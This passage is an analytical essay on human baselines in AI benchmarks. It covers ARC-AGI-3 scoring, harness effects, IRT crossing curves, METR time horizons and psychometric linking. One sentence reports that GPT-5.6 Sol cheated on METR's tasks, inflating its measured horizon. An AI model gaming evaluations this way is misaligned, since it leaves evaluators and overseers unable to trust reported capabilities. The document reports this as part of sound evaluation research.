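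The baseline h has changed since the launch in March 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, it was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, with a cap of 100%. ARC Prize later switched to the median player because one lucky choice early in a level could produce a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. It also raised the cap so that one weak level would no longer drag down the score of an otherwise excellent game. If five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions and a model takes 50, the model scores 25% against the second-best player and 64% against the median.

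The actual effect was much smaller, at about half a percentage point for both people and models. One likely reason is that the median covers only players who finished the level. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the lower-ranked of the two middle players. With two or three finishers, the median player is therefore still the second-best. Five of the 25 public environments had no more than three finishers on the last level, which has the most weight. The baseline also mattered little for models at the time because they finished so few levels.

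Matching the median finisher is harder than matching the median player. If 42% of players beat an environment, a model that equals the median finisher on the last level has done better than the 58% who failed and half of the 42% who finished, or about 79% of everyone who tried.

The average tester's score on this scale is therefore well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates it at 48% from the published game logs. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the figure is plausible given how many people failed. The average score can be higher than the 42% win rate because players earn partial credit for the levels they finish. On the environment ar25, for example, five of ten players finished all eight levels, and four others finished at least five. If everyone had matched the baseline on each level they finished, the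 ten would have averaged 74%.

### Ability, scoring and harness

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and three other leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. In a forum post, momom2 argues that ARC Prize chose its metric to guarantee high human scores and penalize anything below them. The first claim is fair, since keeping only environments that people have beaten guarantees a human score of 100%. But the scoring rule explains little of the gap between humans and models at launch.

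ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. If this limit applied to the launch runs, the levels Opus 4.6 finished had at most an eighth of the total weight, because its total score was 0.5%. Full credit for those levels would then have given it no more than 12.5%, far below the average tester's 48%.

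The harness mattered much more. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game history when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public environments. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons between models. ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses, the standard one and a "Provider Adapter" that keeps reasoning and condenses long histories. It tested GPT-6 Astra with both in September 2026.

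| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent called SARBLOH, which finished 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those.

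Better models also account for much of the progress. Even in the standard harness, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, two months before Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the spring and found that the models often identified what an action did but not the rules of the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck. Lost memory can't easily explain this error, since the theory carried over between levels, though it may explain other failures to learn.

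How much a better harness helps depends on the model's ability, because a weak model may be unable to use it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the model run code to search its own game history. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, a game that half of its human players beat. On bp35, the game that the smallest share of people beat, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize objects that such harnesses contain human insight into the games. This objection is reasonable for the Duke harness, whose builders had worked on three of the public games, but weaker for general settings that OpenAI already uses in its products. People also remember their earlier reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness with memory seems the closer match for comparing models with people. A shared minimal harness is easier to justify for comparing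 models with one another.

By September, whether humans or AI models were ahead depended on which human score was used. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is 37 points below the official human score but about 15 points above the average tester's 48%. The comparison with the average tester is rough because the testers' score comes from the public environments and Astra's from a semi-private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public set as materially easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes it as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, which is consistent with the paper. If the paper is right, people would also average less than 48% on the semi-private set, and Astra's lead would be larger.

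The choice of how to compute the human score matters less for the newest leading models. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Several smaller models still scored below 6%. They were behind people by all of these measures except the strictest majority-voting rules, and then only on games the models might happen to win.

### Averages over unlike people

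An average can also be unlike any individual player's result. On the environment ka59, three of ten players finished all seven levels, two finished five or six, and the other five finished at most one. The average was 3.4 levels, but no player finished two, three or four. This split arises partly because a player stuck on one level can't reach the next, but people also differ a great deal in ability.

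Averaging over people of different abilities can make the human and AI success curves cross even when the Rasch model holds exactly. This happens, for example, when half the people have ability −2, half have ability 2, and an AI model has ability 0.5.

| Chance of success | b = −2 | b = 0 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able half | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Abler half | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Average of all people | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
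| Model | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The model beats the less able half and loses to the more able half at every difficulty, so no individual's curve crosses the model's, but the average curve crosses it at a difficulty of about 0.9. On easy items, the more able half scores almost 100%, so it leads the model by only 6 points, while the less able half trails by 42. On hard items, the less able half scores close to zero, so it trails by only 16 points, while the more able half leads by 32.

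A change in the item mix can therefore reverse the ranking. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy items (b = −2) and hard items (b = 2), the model leads by 55% to 50%. If only 20% of the items are easy, people lead by 36% to 33%. The two tie when about 29% are easy. The earlier proof that a single scale rules out reversals still holds, because it compares individual test takers. "The average person" here is not an individual test taker, since no person has a Rasch curve that passes through 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26.

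The effect does not need two separate groups. If people's abilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, their average curve is close to that of one test taker whose slope is

α = 1 / √(1 + πs²/8)

The slope is 1 if everyone has the same ability, about 0.85 if s is 1, and about 0.62 if s is 2. The more people differ in ability, the flatter their average curve, and the better they seem to hold up on hard items compared with a single model. A panel of similar experts would have a steeper curve than a sample of the general public, as well as higher ability.

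Comparing the model with the median person avoids this problem. If everyone answers the same items, the person with the median ability also has the median expected score. That person has an ordinary Rasch curve, which can't cross the model's. The share of people whom the model outscores is just as stable. In the example, it is one half on every item mix, apart from chance variation.

ARC-AGI-3's human baseline for each level is the median of only the players who finish that level. As levels get harder, weaker players drop out, so the baseline comes from a stronger group. A model of constant ability could therefore fall further behind the baseline on later levels even if its rank among all the players stayed the same.

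### What people are allowed to see

People's scores also depend on how researchers present the items. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HumanVQA* with 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. They reduced every question to two answer options in the main study and used the original options in a follow-up. Across both studies, 153 people took part. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the image.

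| Time with the image | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues tested 20 models, of which 13 beat people in the first condition but only 6 in the last. The difference between the best and worst conditions was 14 points overall and reached 24 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. This effect could lead two benchmarks to rank people and models differently, although, as with a change of harness, it is not a ranking reversal in the strict sense.

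Even the most generous condition did not show the best people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6% at best, while the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen of fixed size without zooming in. The answer options also affect the human score. Restoring the original two to five options on 192 questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right.

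Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and letting people view the image at their own pace, because this is closest to how models take the test. They also recommend giving people and models the same items, options and scoring, and allowing zoom when an answer depends on fine detail. Their own majority answers count ties as correct, which favours people. This matters most on items with an even number of answers, and each item had only four to nine answers in each condition.

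### Standards for human baselines

Few benchmark reports give readers enough information to judge how the human score was computed. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human score, and about 28 gave a score but not the number of people behind it. Only about a fifth gave both. One report stated a time limit for people, and one gave the screen resolution.

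*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a higher standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If the human score is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's score, developers should justify the choice. They would therefore need to justify using "at least two people solved it" or a median of finishers. ARC Prize has published reasons for both.

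*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard. The reports predate the standard, and none met all its requirements. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared it with published expert scores and found that it beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

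One of those comparisons also shows how hard it is to add a human baseline afterwards. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the experts had to identify every correct option, which was considerably harder than Gemini's task of picking a single correct one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the single-answer format but only 44% when it had to find all the correct options, although the question sets also differed slightly. The added baseline therefore probably understates the experts' performance relative to Gemini's.

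## Task length and time allowed

Time can affect a comparison between people and models in two ways. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to finish a task, so it can serve as a measure of difficulty. Time allowed is a test condition: how long each side may work. Evaluators can change one without the other. A task that takes a skilled person eight hours is still an eight-hour task if everyone has to stop after two.

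### More time on the same tasks

The clearest evidence on time allowed comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven open-ended problems in research engineering. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The experts and the AI agents (models that can run code and use other tools) got the same starting solution, hardware and way to check their score as they worked.

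| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People narrowly beat the best agents |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

The problems are the same in every row, so this is not a ranking reversal in the strict sense, and neither is a change in ranking caused by a longer look at an image. But two benchmarks with the same problems and different deadlines would still have ranked people and these agents in opposite orders.

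The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents submitted new solutions over ten times faster than the experts, an advantage that matters most when time is short. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the kernel problem, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

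Humans and AI agents are both scored by "best-of-k", the best result from k separate attempts. An agent can split eight hours into four two-hour runs, for example. The human score at eight hours comes from single attempts, while the human score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts by different experts.

Taking the best of several attempts helps more when results vary more. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. Going from 8 to 32 hours therefore adds 1.03 standard deviations for people, who go from one attempt to four, but only 0.74 for an agent that goes from 4 two-hour runs to 16. People's results also vary more because some experts are more skilled than others. Part of the wider human lead at 32 hours may therefore come from picking the best of four experts. But extra runs help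 agents a lot if their successes are rare. If 5% of runs succeed, the chance of at least one success rises from 19% with 4 runs to 56% with 16.

The change of leader between two and eight hours does not have this problem, because people had only one attempt at both points. A smaller weakness is that every expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score must come from unfinished work. Experts with a two-hour deadline might have planned less and scored higher.

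### Task length as a difficulty scale

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on task length instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing stock trades run much faster. Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

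P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

This is the formula P = σ(α(θ − b)) from the example with crossing curves, with ability θ = log₂ h, difficulty b = log₂ t, and slope α = β. A time horizon is therefore a point on a success curve that uses human time as its difficulty scale. Unlike ordinary IRT, the method does not estimate difficulty from the models' answers.

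METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. At that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, a fifth as long, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

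A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR limited the agents' time and tokens, but gave them enough computing power for their performance to level off. A horizon therefore describes how success changes with task length, and is little evidence of what would happen under a tight deadline.

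Task length also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task rated at two hours is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do.

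Task length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, so failed attempts do not count towards it. Almost half of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that taking these failures into account would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks that the models solve would count as longer.

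The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with an IRT model fitted to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling over most of the range, but almost not at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Replacing a benchmark's 3-minute tasks with 25-minute ones would make it take people much longer but make it hardly any harder for AI models.

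Nguyen and Fithian also compared fitting a separate slope for each AI model with fitting one slope for all of them. The shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. If AI models share a slope, adding longer tasks can't reverse the ranking of any two of them. But the analysis didn't include people, whose slope may be different.

### Differences between domains

Two benchmarks with the same task lengths can rank people and a model differently if the tasks differ in content. In 2025, METR estimated horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for leading models on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in computer use. With a slope of 0.6, it succeeds on 84% of 15-minute programming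 tasks but only 15% of 15-minute computer tasks. People who succeed on 72% of both would rank below the model in programming and above it in computer use.

Horizons have grown a lot since then, and the computer-use figures were rough even at the time. METR often had only an overall score for each model and had to assume how steeply its success rate fell as tasks got longer. One possible reason for the gap is inaccurate mouse clicks, which the makers of one of the two computer-use benchmarks blamed for 75% of the failures they examined. If so, better tools could close much of the gap even if models got no better at planning long tasks.

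In some domains, task length barely predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes. METR does not consider such a horizon meaningful, because a question about a long video need not take more steps to answer. Video length is also a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer, since people can skip through the video. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it.

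### Where the human and model curves cross

People also succeed less often on longer tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates that people succeed 22% of the time on 16-hour tasks, and compares their success rates across task lengths with those of several models. GPT-5's 50% horizon, 2.3 hours, was longer than people's, but people did better on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

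These figures are enough to reconstruct the two curves approximately. The slope is about 0.37 for people and 0.61 for GPT-5.

| Task length | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4.5 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 55% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 67% | 36% | 15% |

On a benchmark made only of 15-minute and 16-hour tasks, GPT-5 ranks above people until about 70% of the tasks are 16-hour tasks, after which the ranking reverses.

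Sorting items by people's results usually flattens the model's curve, so sorting the tasks by human time does not obviously explain why people have the flatter curve here. But the task lengths come only from successful attempts. A task that most people fail but a few solve quickly therefore counts as short, which weakens the link between recorded length and human success and flattens the human curve.

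The human figures for long tasks may also be too low. METR does not use human success rates to calculate its time horizons for software tasks, because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* acknowledges that people had weak incentives to finish long tasks, but argues that an imperfect human comparison is still better than a fixed 50% target, which people miss on long tasks.

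The crossing point is very sensitive to the human baseline. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, the same method put it at 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years, because the formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which was close to zero. In effect, Claude was ahead at every length tested. But *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* adds that if people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes. The data were not enough to tell whether longer tasks would favor this model or people.

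### Half-lives

The shape of the curves may reveal why people and models differ. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of task length, however far it has got. Its chance of success is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h works like a radioactive half-life, because each additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Ord attributes this to long tasks being chains of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

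Under the formula, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. The formula also implies that the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

If people and models both had constant failure rates, the test taker with the longer half-life would lead at every task length, so adding long tasks could never reverse the ranking of two test takers. The chance of success would depend only on the ratio of task length t to half-life h, or equivalently on log h − log t, which is the single-scale form that rules out reversals.

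People as a group succeed at long tasks more often than this pattern predicts. With 50% success at 1.5 hours, the formula predicts 25% at 3 hours, about 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord observed that people were still above 20% at 12 hours, and compared this with a prediction of about 6%. That prediction halves the success rate each time task length doubles, whereas the formula squares it, so the gap is larger than his comparison suggests. One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and fixing earlier mistakes. In that case, an individual person would improve relative to a model as tasks got longer.

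Ord also offers a less interesting explanation. The group mixes more and less able people, and the average success rate of such a group falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose half the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. Together they succeed on 51% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, close to the real figures, even though each person's failure rate is constant. The human average could then be below a model's on short tasks and above it on longer ones, without any individual overtaking the model.

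Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change with task length. It can be written as

P = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for people and every model, at about 0.37 for people and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The effect of κ is easiest to see when people and models have the same 50% horizon, here 1.5 hours.

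| κ | 15-minute tasks | 1.5-hour tasks | 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 89% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (some of the best models) | 79% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 70% | 50% | 22% |

On these estimates, adding long tasks to a benchmark favors people, and adding short tasks favors models. With the 50% horizons of people and GPT-5, the curves cross between about 3 and 4.6 hours, depending on the value of κ (0.6 to 0.9) for GPT-5. The upper end agrees with the crossing from the logistic curves.

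The agreement is reassuring, but the fits share most of their data. The two curves also fit about equally well. Hamilton found that his curve fitted 7 models better and the logistic curve fitted 7 better. The curves give similar horizons for success rates between 20% and 80% but very different ones near 100%. So it would be unwise to use either to predict who leads on tasks that nearly everyone solves, or on tasks much longer than those in the data.

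Hamilton interprets the low human κ as a sign that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. But the data come from separate tasks of different lengths and do not record when each failure occurred. Ord's point about mixtures applies to tasks as well as to people. If some tasks of a given length are easy and others are very hard, the longest tasks that an agent solves will mostly be easy, and its failure rate will seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

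Tasks of the same length do vary this much in difficulty for models. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, whereas about 60% would have if length alone had determined the chance of success. A value of κ below 1 therefore isn't good evidence that agents recover from their mistakes. Whatever the cause, the lower value for people still predicts that the human average will improve relative to models on longer tasks of the kind METR used.

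When Hamilton added newer results in February 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same overall failure rate as people but still had a higher κ. The higher κ fits poorly with the nearly parallel logistic curves of people and Claude Opus 4.5. Two reasonable analyses of largely the same tasks gave different answers about whether people would overtake the best model of the time on longer tasks.

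### Newer models and longer tasks

The models that lost to people at eight hours in RE-Bench are now two years old. METR's horizon tests include RE-Bench's seven problems as eight-hour tasks, and Kwa and colleagues count a run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model with a 50% horizon of more than eight hours should therefore reach this average about half the time, if the problems are typical for their length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

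So people have very probably lost the narrow lead they had at eight hours. Agents also work faster than people, which leaves time for several runs, although repeated runs help less if they tend to fail on the same problems. Horizons don't measure how each side's score improves with additional time, so they can't be used to tell whether people would still overtake the newest models with 32 hours or more. Finding out would require new scores from both sides at several time limits.

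Horizons this long are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also notes that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was a bigger problem than the small number of tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

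METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

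Grading an argument can be quick, so the human lead there may have little to do with task length. But long projects outside benchmarks often require judgment and produce results that can't be checked automatically. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. If people regain the lead on a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, the cause could be the length, the need for judgment, or both. Evaluators can separate the two effects by adding long tasks with checkable answers and short tasks that need judgment.

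## Common scales for humans and models, and what "human-level" can mean

A raw score describes performance on the items in one benchmark. If people and models shared an ability scale, we could also use it to predict which would score higher on other mixes of items. Psychometricians face a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of an exam. They solve it by linking, which puts both groups on one scale.

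### Linking two groups

Suppose an analyst fits the Rasch model separately to people's answers and to AI models' answers, and sets the average ability in each group to zero. An ability of 1 then means something different on each scale. Anchor items, which both groups answered, connect the two scales. If an anchor item is equally hard for both groups, its two difficulty estimates differ only because the scales have different zeros.

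| Anchor item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty on the human scale | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difficulty on the model scale | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Items 1 to 4 are each one unit easier on the model scale, which implies that the average model is one unit more able than the average person. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty on the model scale puts both groups on the human scale. Item 5 then has a difficulty of 2.5 for models and 1 for people, so it isn't a fair anchor. An analyst who overlooks this and averages all five items gets a shift of 0.7 instead of 1. The models then look less able than they are, and items 1 to 4 each look 0.3 units easier for models than for people.

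Instead of fitting each group separately, analysts can take the item difficulties from one group, usually people, hold them fixed, and find the ability that best matches each model's answers. They can also pool everyone's answers and estimate a single set of difficulties. Both methods produce an ability estimate for any model, even if the order of item difficulty for that model is completely different from the order for people, so the estimate alone is not evidence that the scale fits.

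### Testing for items that behave differently

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a common test for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item favours one of two equally able groups. The analyst sorts people and models into bands by total score, then counts each band's right and wrong answers to one item. In an invented example, 100 people and 100 models answer the item.

| Total score | People who got it right | Models that got it right | Odds ratio |
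|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 60 | 5 of 20 | 3 |
| Middle | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 3 |
| High | 18 of 20 | 45 of 60 | 3 |
| All | 63 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.1 |

People do much better on the item than models with similar total scores. The odds ratio is people's odds of a right answer divided by models' odds. Over all test takers it is close to 1, which makes the item look about equally hard for both groups, because more of the models have high total scores.

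The next step is to combine the bands into one ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A people answer correctly and B incorrectly, C models answer correctly and D incorrectly, and N is the total number of test takers. Here α is 12.75 / 4.25, or 3. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of α is the item's difficulty for models minus its difficulty for people, because the matched abilities cancel out. The item is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1 units, harder for models.

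Finally, the analyst checks whether luck could explain the result. If the item were equally hard for matched people and models, we would expect people to give 54.5 right answers, with a standard deviation of 2.9. They gave 63, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent, but models from one family often make the same mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

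The example shows uniform differential item functioning, because people have the advantage in every band. The advantage can also change sides, for example if the odds ratio is 3 in the low band, 1 in the middle and 1/3 in the high band. The combined ratio may then be close to 1, and the procedure will miss the problem. Logistic regression can detect this non-uniform kind:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

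Here s is the total score, and g is 0 for people and 1 for models. The analyst first fits the equation with s alone, then adds g, and then the product sg. If adding g improves the fit by more than chance would, one group has a uniform advantage. If adding sg improves it further, the advantage depends on ability.

If models have steeper success curves than people, the tests will tend to flag easy items as favouring models and hard items as favouring people. This pattern is a sign that the curves cross, which can reverse a ranking.

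These tests become unreliable when most items differ in difficulty for equally able people and models. Suppose that eight out of ten items are one unit harder for models than for equally able people, and the other two are equally hard for both. Linking on all ten items makes the models look 0.8 units less able than they are. The eight unfair items then seem only 0.2 units harder for models, while the two fair ones seem 0.8 units easier. An analyst would probably discard the two fair items and keep the unfair ones.

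More data would not show whether models are less able or most items are unfairly hard for them, because the answers look the same in both cases. The analyst has to argue from the items' content which ones are fair anchors. If some items are unexpectedly hard for models and others for people, without any pattern, there may be no common ability to estimate. In that case, it is better to look for kinds of item on which the groups agree, as people and models did within each family of puzzles, or to report raw scores on a stated set of items.

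### Scales based on students' answers

The international mathematics and science study TIMSS has unusually good human data. In 2011, it tested about 4,000 eighth-grade students from randomly sampled schools in each of 56 countries and regions. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) gave four models the 88 mathematics items that TIMSS had released. They ran each model with 11 slightly different prompts and marked the answers by hand, using the official rules. They estimated the models' abilities with the official item parameters, which come from students' answers.

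GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, ranked first by both raw score and estimated ability, with South Korea second. Its lead was statistically significant for raw scores (p < 0.01) but not for ability (p = 0.24). Fang and colleagues conclude from the IRT analysis that GPT-4V's performance was not superhuman. But a p-value of 0.24 means only that we can't tell from these data which was better. South Korea's result is also an average, so even if GPT-4V had a clear lead, many Korean students would still be ahead of it.

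This scale can't show a ranking reversal between students and GPT-4V. Each item has a single curve for all test takers, and the earlier proof shows that the abler test taker then leads on every mix of items. If students struggled with algebra and GPT-4V with diagrams, the method would still give GPT-4V a single ability score. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that using tests validated only on people is debatable, and they call for tests validated on models too.

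Brazil's university entrance exam, ENEM, also has an official IRT calibration based on candidates' answers. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, applied it to ten language models, using 358 questions from 2022 and 2023. They also fitted a second IRT model to candidates' answers, with a separate ability for each of the exam's four subject areas. The table shows these abilities for two of the language models. The average candidate has an ability of about 0 in each area, and the unit is one standard deviation.

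| | Right answers overall | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Human sciences | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | −0.42 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Estimating four abilities, one for each subject area, can reveal reversals that depend on content. R1 would lead on an exam with more mathematics, and GPT-4o would lead on one with more history and geography. GPT-4o's standing relative to people also varies by subject. It is roughly level with the top 2% of candidates in human sciences, but in mathematics it answered 30% of the questions correctly, while candidates averaged 34%. But within each subject area, every question still has one curve for everyone, which rules out reversals.

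Some of the estimated mathematics abilities are hard to believe. Llama 4 Scout got 12 of 44 questions right, GPT-4o got 13 and Llama 4 Maverick got 14, but their estimated abilities were in the opposite order, at 0.80, −0.42 and −0.62. In the three-parameter model, estimates depend on which questions a test taker got right. Right answers to hard questions count for little if the test taker missed easy ones, because they look like guesses. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would give about nine right answers, and these estimates therefore depend on a handful of questions. Scout got fewer right answers than the average candidate, so it is implausible that its ability is 0.8 standard deviations higher than that candidate's.

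The testing conditions may also have lowered the models' scores. Taschetto and Fileto cite an earlier evaluation of the same two exams in which GPT-4o scored close to 88%, 13 points higher than in their own test.

### A joint scale for people and models

A common scale can also be estimated from people's and models' answers together. Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *AUDITA*, a benchmark of 9,690 questions about sound clips, such as which film a theme comes from. They recruited people from online quiz communities, tested 18 models, and fitted a single two-parameter item response model to both groups' answers. When test takers had to answer in their own words, people got 32.1% right and models averaged 8.9%. Average ability was about 0 for people and −2.9 for models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ability of −1.7.

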